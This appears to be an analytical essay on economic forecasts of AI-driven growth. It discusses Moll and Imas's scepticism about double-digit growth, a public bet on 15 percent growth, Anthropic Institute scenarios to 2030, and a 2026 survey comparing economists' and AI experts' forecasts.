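Moll and Imas accept that AI is improving explosively, and Imas works on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind. They also accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, and show that a slightly extended textbook model can produce it. They nevertheless consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

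1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The assumption about spending is the least obvious. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it. Suppose half of spending goes to products that AI makes, whose output grows by 20 percent a year, and half to products that still need people, whose output grows by 1 percent. GDP then grows by 10.5 percent. If the AI products become so cheap that they take only a fifth of spending, GDP grows by 4.8 percent, even though output of those products still grows by 20 percent. Moll and Imas mention several things that people's money could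 keep going to, including messy jobs that AI can't fully take over, services that people want from another person, and scarce physical inputs.

They also recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later to reach the same level. For example, if growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by the fifteenth would take about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten.

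This arithmetic is a good check on careless predictions, but it isn't evidence about AI, because people's sense of a plausible income in 2041 comes mostly from a past in which growth was slow. An economy that grows by 10 percent a year for 15 years becomes about four times as large. That would be astonishing for America, but China grew at about that rate for long periods.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

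Moll has bet money on his view. In August 2026 he and four others agreed the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, America's inflation-adjusted GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The bet measures growth from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. It also counts only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

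The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Andrew Ho staked another $200,000 against a total of $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if it has a 20 percent chance of winning, which suggests that Moll thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher. Moll would still win if growth reached 12 percent, well above his own baseline, so a win for him wouldn't show that double-digit growth was impossible.

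### Replies to Moll and Imas

Some of the five assumptions are less necessary than they look. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with the $15,000 AI worker reaches 30 percent growth with no technological progress, so explosive progress in research would help but isn't essential if AI workers are cheap enough. Cyberattacks would have to do more damage each year to keep growth down. An attack that destroyed 5 percent of output would cut growth sharply that year, but growth would be normal or higher the next year.

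Demand need not collapse either, even if wages do. In a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, described in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year while wages fall by about 85 percent. The owners of capital receive the income that workers lose, and they can spend it or build more machines with it. But they might not do so fast enough to sustain demand, and society might intervene if wages fell that far.

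Defenders of fast growth also cite history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, Besiroglu argues that growth has sped up greatly before, after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. Poorer countries have also grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones, which shows that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations at that pace. But they were copying technology that already worked elsewhere, whereas America would have to work out how to use AI while it was still changing.

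After these replies, the main disputes are whether automation will be fast and economy-wide, and whether spending on what AI makes will continue. Moll and Imas have the better case on both for the next few years, since most companies still spend very little on AI and much work is physical. Their case is weaker towards the end of their 10- to 15-year period, because if the AI Futures Project is right that AI could soon automate all white-collar work, there would be a decade left to automate much of the rest.

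### Anthropic's own scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) helps put Amodei's 10 to 15 percent in context. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026, though the paper doesn't necessarily represent Anthropic's views. It models what different rates of AI progress and adoption would do to the American economy by the start of 2030, and attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios. As in Jones's argument about weak links, tasks in the model hold each other back, with an elasticity of 0.5.

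| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that share that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

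Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and it would probably win MacAskill his bet. The substantial scenario is slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of the total. That share would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year to reach 30 percent by 2030. The substantial scenario requires growth of about 1.85-fold a year, and the modest one about 1.35-fold.

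The leading labs' combined sales have also been growing about 2.4-fold a year since August, so the extreme scenario isn't an absurd extension of recent trends. But sales don't directly measure use, and much of the labs' growth has come from programmers. The extreme scenario requires AI to do nearly half of all cognitive work, in law offices, hospitals and sales departments as well as software companies.

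The extreme scenario and GATE differ more on when automation happens than on its effect. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of labour's tasks and growth is 15 percent a year. In GATE, AI can do 30 percent of those tasks and growth is above 20 percent. GATE reaches that point about three years earlier, with a level of investment that nobody is making.

Faster research adds little to growth in any of the Anthropic scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Research still depends on physical work such as experiments, and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some ways research and automation can speed each other up. The model also leaves out robotics, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030.

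In the extreme scenario, many workers would be worse off despite the boom. Cognitive workers' wages would be 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and nearly 18 percent of them would be unemployed, while wages in other jobs would be a third higher. Total labour income would hardly change, so nearly all of the extra output would go to the owners of capital. The size of the boom depends on how easily companies can add data centres and other equipment. If capital responded much less to higher returns than the model assumes, GDP would be 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent.

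### Trillions in sales without explosive growth

The scenarios give a rough idea of how much AI companies could earn at each rate of growth. In the substantial scenario, AI does 9 percent of workers' tasks on its own (12 percent × 0.75). If that happened worldwide, it would replace work that now costs about $4.5 trillion a year in wages. AI would do this work for 36 percent less in the scenario, so customers would pay at most about $2.9 trillion. If competition pushed the price down to a quarter of the old wage, they would pay $1.1 trillion.

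| Scenario | American GDP growth in 2030 | AI sales at the scenario's costs | AI sales at a quarter of the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | $0.7 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| Substantial | 5.4% | $2.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Extreme | 15.4% | $6.1 trillion | $3.4 trillion |

These figures probably overstate AI use in poorer countries, but they leave out household spending and tools that help workers without replacing them. Even so, $2 trillion a year is easily compatible with growth of about 5 percent, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. The lower price makes Amodei's revenue forecast harder to meet, but $2 trillion would still fall between the substantial and extreme scenarios.

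But if sales kept tripling after 2030, ordinary growth couldn't support them for long. They would rise from $2 trillion at the end of 2029 to $18 trillion at the end of 2031 and $162 trillion at the end of 2033. World GDP would be only about $150 trillion by then if it kept growing by 3 percent a year. Even if customers spent the equivalent of two fifths of world GDP on AI, GDP would have to reach about $400 trillion to support those sales, which would take growth of 19 percent a year from now on.

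## What surveys show about why experts disagree

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend a good deal on who makes them. The economist Tom Cunningham collected forecasts for 2025 to 2035 and sorted them into two groups. Most economists and official institutions expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most people in or close to the AI industry expect it to add 3 to 30.

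Some economists' estimates are well above the usual range. Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation reaches growth of about 18 percent a year. In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek estimated 2.8 points a year by adding two effects. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that such work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives a gain of 18 percent, or 1.8 points a year for a decade. They then added one point a year for faster innovation. Among AI forecasters, Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's GATE model, thinks the 30 percent growth that the model predicts by default will take longer to arrive.

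The figures in the list measure different things. Acemoglu's 0.07 points is for total factor productivity. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points is for output per hour, over the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is the economy's total growth rate, though the column is for growth that AI adds. The low forecasts also aren't independent. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's method, and the IMF team started from his three main inputs.

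Better accounting wouldn't remove a gap between 0.1 and 30 percentage points of growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That must be a cumulative total for the decade, since even 30 percent annual growth would raise American GDP to only about $350 trillion in 2035.

Cunningham argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks the two camps mostly accept the same economic reasoning but expect AI to improve at very different speeds. If he is right, economists who come to expect very capable AI should raise their growth forecasts a lot.

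### Three levels of AI, similar growth

Karger and colleagues tested this in their March 2026 study. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. About half the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest studied AI policy. Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

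| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Laboratories that need only human assistants and make quick improvements | Years of research done in months or days |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Prize-winning novels |
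| Physical work | Robots slowly load dishwashers in some homes | Robots do it as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Robots do household and factory work better than most people |

In these descriptions, an ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional, but it counts even if hardly anyone uses it yet.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their combined average for moderate or rapid progress was 61 percent, and the other groups' averages ranged from 55 to 62 percent. Respondents then forecast American GDP growth, first overall and then under each scenario.

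| Median forecast of yearly growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Most government and private forecasters expect growth of about 2 percent, so 2.5 percent is slightly optimistic. Growth of 3.5 percent would be very good, but still far below what Amodei expects. The last full decade in which America grew that fast was 1992 to 2001.

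In the rapid case, economists expected bigger changes for workers than for GDP. They thought the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain their growth forecasts. They also mentioned an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity. The respondents with the highest forecasts wrote more about scientific breakthroughs.

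The 3.3 percent forecast for the rapid case is weaker evidence than it looks. The scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the forecast covers growth only up to the beginning of that year. The forecast is also a five-year average, which makes a late boom hard to see. Four years of 2.5 percent growth followed by one year of 15 percent would average 4.9 percent a year.

The forecast for 2045–2049 is a better test because, by then, AI that outdoes people at most mental and physical work would have existed for about 15 years. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.5 percent, and the typical economist gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 7 percent or more.

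### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the disagreement was about AI and how much was about economics. They pooled the forecasts into a single distribution of possible growth rates and divided its variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts. Two parts come from each person's own uncertainty. The other two come from differences between people, one over how likely rapid AI progress is and the other over how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI.

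Two imaginary forecasters illustrate the method. The first gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it. The second gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. The method shows that their forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is.

| Share of the total variance | Imaginary pair | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 |
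|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Own uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For the real economists, the last two rows are reversed. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 16.1 percent of the variance and disagreement about its arrival for 0.3 percent. The AI experts' figures are similar, at 14.3 percent for effects and 0.5 percent for arrival. In both groups, people's own uncertainty accounts for several times more of the variance than all their disagreements combined.

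Some of the disagreement that the method attributes to AI's effects is really about AI itself. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may have imagined different AI systems when they read the description of the rapid scenario. The researchers also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so an economist who expected slow progress and one who expected moderate progress could appear to disagree about economics. Merging the scenarios can't explain much of the disagreement, though, because the median economist expected growth to be only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one.

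The study also captures little of the dispute between economists and people like Amodei. Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10 percent when pooling them, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating, so forecasts of 15 or 30 percent count as 10.

The 0.3 percent is also so small because economists thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so disagreement about its odds makes little difference to their forecasts. The table compares a typical economist with an invented optimist who gives rapid progress a 90 percent chance and expects it to bring 12 percent growth. It shows the average growth that each combination of their beliefs implies, assuming both expect 2.4 percent growth without rapid progress.

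| | 14% chance of rapid progress | 90% chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress brings 3.3% growth | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Rapid progress brings 12% growth | 3.7% | 11.0% |

Convincing the economist that rapid progress is nearly certain closes only 8 percent of the gap with the optimist, and convincing the economist only about its effects closes 14 percent. The remaining 78 percent closes only when the economist accepts both beliefs, so the two camps can sincerely have different ideas of what they disagree about.

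Cunningham's explanation still fits poorly with what economists believe. A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the main study, but the median growth forecast to 2030 was 2.5 percent in both. Moll and Imas are an even clearer case, since they think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun and still expect growth of 4 to 5 percent.

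Bayesian Investor, a blogger and superforecaster who took part, objects to separating the two questions. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), the blogger argues that very capable AI could set up new companies staffed mostly by AI. These companies wouldn't have to wait for old firms to change their habits, so how fast AI spreads would depend on how capable it is. The blogger gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050.

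This is a good objection to the long-range results. An economist who expects 3.5 percent growth in the 2040s may doubt that AI could run whole companies, and that doubt is partly a belief about AI. The objection matters less for the next few years because existing firms will still make up most of the economy. The blogger also thought that slow adoption probably explained most of the disagreement about 2030.

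### The scenarios in late 2026

Parts of the slow scenario are already out of date. In it, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems at the end of 2030, but a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026. The scenario also has AI completing half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. In METR's latest tests, the best public models had the same success rate on tasks as long as 27 hours. But on real work, OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of two- to four-hour research tasks, so models may not have met the scenario's software standard yet.

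The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all jobs of up to five days, or 40 working hours. In METR's February estimates, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 14 times as long at 50 percent success as at 80 percent. If that ratio still holds, today's best models have a horizon of about two hours at 80 percent success. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 40 hours in about 16 months, around the spring of 2028. "Almost all" means more than 80 percent, but if the higher success rate takes two more doublings, that would add only seven months.

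The physical parts of the scenario could take longer. Building a robotaxi that can go anywhere a person can drive is very different from completing a software project. Respondents whose expectations differed from the written scenarios usually expected faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

If economists ruled out the slow scenario and divided its 39 percent probability proportionally between the other two, their expected growth to 2030 would rise only from about 2.5 to 2.8 percent, based on their median forecasts for each scenario. More AI progress of the kind seen in 2026 would therefore do little to persuade them to expect double-digit growth.

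Newer surveys of economists are consistent with that. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists expected growth to continue at about the pace other professional forecasters predict, and that they named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession. The Chinese site Huxiu reports that 54 percent of the 94 economists polled by the Financial Times in October expected AI to bring significant gains to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. "Significant" could mean half a percentage point of extra growth or five points, so the answer is weak evidence of which camp they are in.

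Some individual forecasts are higher. Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The economists in the March study expected growth close to that only with rapid progress.

### The missing question about revenue

The only question Karger and colleagues asked about AI companies' sales was what the leading AI company's annual recurring revenue would be at the end of December 2026. The graph respondents saw ended at $10 billion, OpenAI's figure for June 2025. Anthropic's run rate has since passed $80 billion. Respondents weren't asked to forecast AI revenue for 2030, so the study can't show whether economists reject Amodei's prediction of trillions of dollars a year.

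Two other survey answers hint at why experts disagree. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10 percent of American work hours at the start of 2030, up from around 3 percent in late 2024. If progress was rapid, the forecast rose to 24 percent. The median forecast for AI's share of American electricity in 2030 was 4 percent, or 7.4 percent with rapid progress.

Americans use about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so those shares come to roughly 20 and 37 gigawatts. If each gigawatt brought in $20 billion a year, as Anthropic's compute does now, American data centres would support $400 billion of revenue, or $740 billion with rapid progress. Data centres abroad would add to that, but the economists seem to have had in mind an industry earning well under $2 trillion a year.

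They probably underestimated how much companies would build. Dylan Patel estimates the world's AI compute at about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2026. If a third of that is in America, the country already has more than 20 gigawatts, although data centres don't always draw full power. A forecaster who misjudged construction this badly could still be right about GDP, but would be a poor guide to AI companies' sales.

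### Debates that changed few minds

Economists and technologists have had many chances to persuade each other. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. The median superforecaster gave a 5 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave a 25 percent chance.

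Participants then read each other's reasoning. They could also earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand the best arguments against their own view. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the experts' was still 25 percent, so the gap between the groups had grown from a factor of five to a factor of ten.

The institute suspected that people hadn't engaged deeply enough, since the tournament covered dozens of topics. So it asked 22 people with opposing views on AI to spend 20 to 80 hours each, over two months, on the other side's arguments. They had to summarise those arguments well enough to satisfy the people who held them, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

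The essay's author, who argued the sceptical side in Asterisk's 2023 debate on explosive growth, thinks the arguments are too weak to outweigh what people already believed. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience, hardly any of it about AI. Economic models don't help much, because the same model can produce ordinary or explosive growth depending on its assumptions, as Jones and Tonetti's does. Readers can therefore keep whichever result they already found plausible.

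Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why a sensible person might barely change a forecast after seeing new evidence. The superforecasters' 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, and the experts' 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose both groups see evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Both should double their odds, which takes the superforecasters to about 10 percent and the experts to 40, and widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to about 30. To reach 25 percent, the superforecasters would need evidence more than six times as likely to turn up if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

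One result of the tournament doesn't fit this account. The superforecasters roughly halved their odds and the experts didn't change theirs, but if the groups differed only in their starting beliefs, the same evidence should have changed both groups' odds by the same factor. Participants may have trusted their own group's arguments more, or been reassured that their peers agreed with them.

Asterisk's explanation is about arguments, but people also respond to events, as Patel did to AI's results in mathematics and Imas did to revised productivity figures. Since 2022, economists have seen a lot of evidence about what AI can do and very little about its effect on national output, so it would make sense if they had changed their minds mostly about AI's abilities.

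### Incentives and selection

People at AI companies have an incentive to predict a boom. Many own shares in their employer, and a lab that expects enormous sales can raise money and hire more easily. Their forecasts would be higher even without the money, because people who already believed that AI would transform the economy were more likely to join a lab. But financial interest can't fully explain high forecasts. The AI Futures Project has some of the shortest timelines and wants an industry-wide pause, which would cost the labs a lot of revenue.

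Economists have incentives in the opposite direction, though weaker ones. An economist who wrongly forecasts 15 percent growth will look more foolish than one who wrongly forecasts 2.5 percent, because many other economists will have made the lower forecast too. Economists have also spent their careers studying rich countries that never kept up double-digit growth. That experience makes their forecasts better if AI resembles earlier technologies, but worse if it doesn't.

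Superforecasters look more neutral, but most of them earned the title by answering geopolitical questions, usually about the next year or so, for which recent history is a good guide. Their record is therefore a much stronger reason to trust their forecasts for 2027 than their forecasts for 2050.

The March study paid experts $100 an hour and gave prizes for the best explanations rather than the most accurate forecasts, because nobody can yet check forecasts for 2050. Karger and colleagues accept that displaying past growth prominently on the forecasting page may have pulled answers towards the historical average. MacAskill and Moll's bet on 15 percent growth gives both a stronger reason to be accurate, but it shows the views of only a few people.

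Low participation is a more serious problem. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. The blogger Bayesian Investor points out that the list of AI industry staff had 2,209 names, including duplicates, and that 30 of them took part. The blogger suspects that the staff who expected the least from AI were the most willing to take time off work for the survey.

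The February panel is a partial check on that suspicion, because the organisers recruited its members separately. Its AI experts also gave a median forecast of 2.5 percent growth to 2030. Assuming rapid progress, they expected 6 percent in the late 2040s, slightly above the main study's 5.3 percent but far below 30 percent. The panel may still have missed the most optimistic people, since only 20 of the 76 industry members in its early rounds worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.
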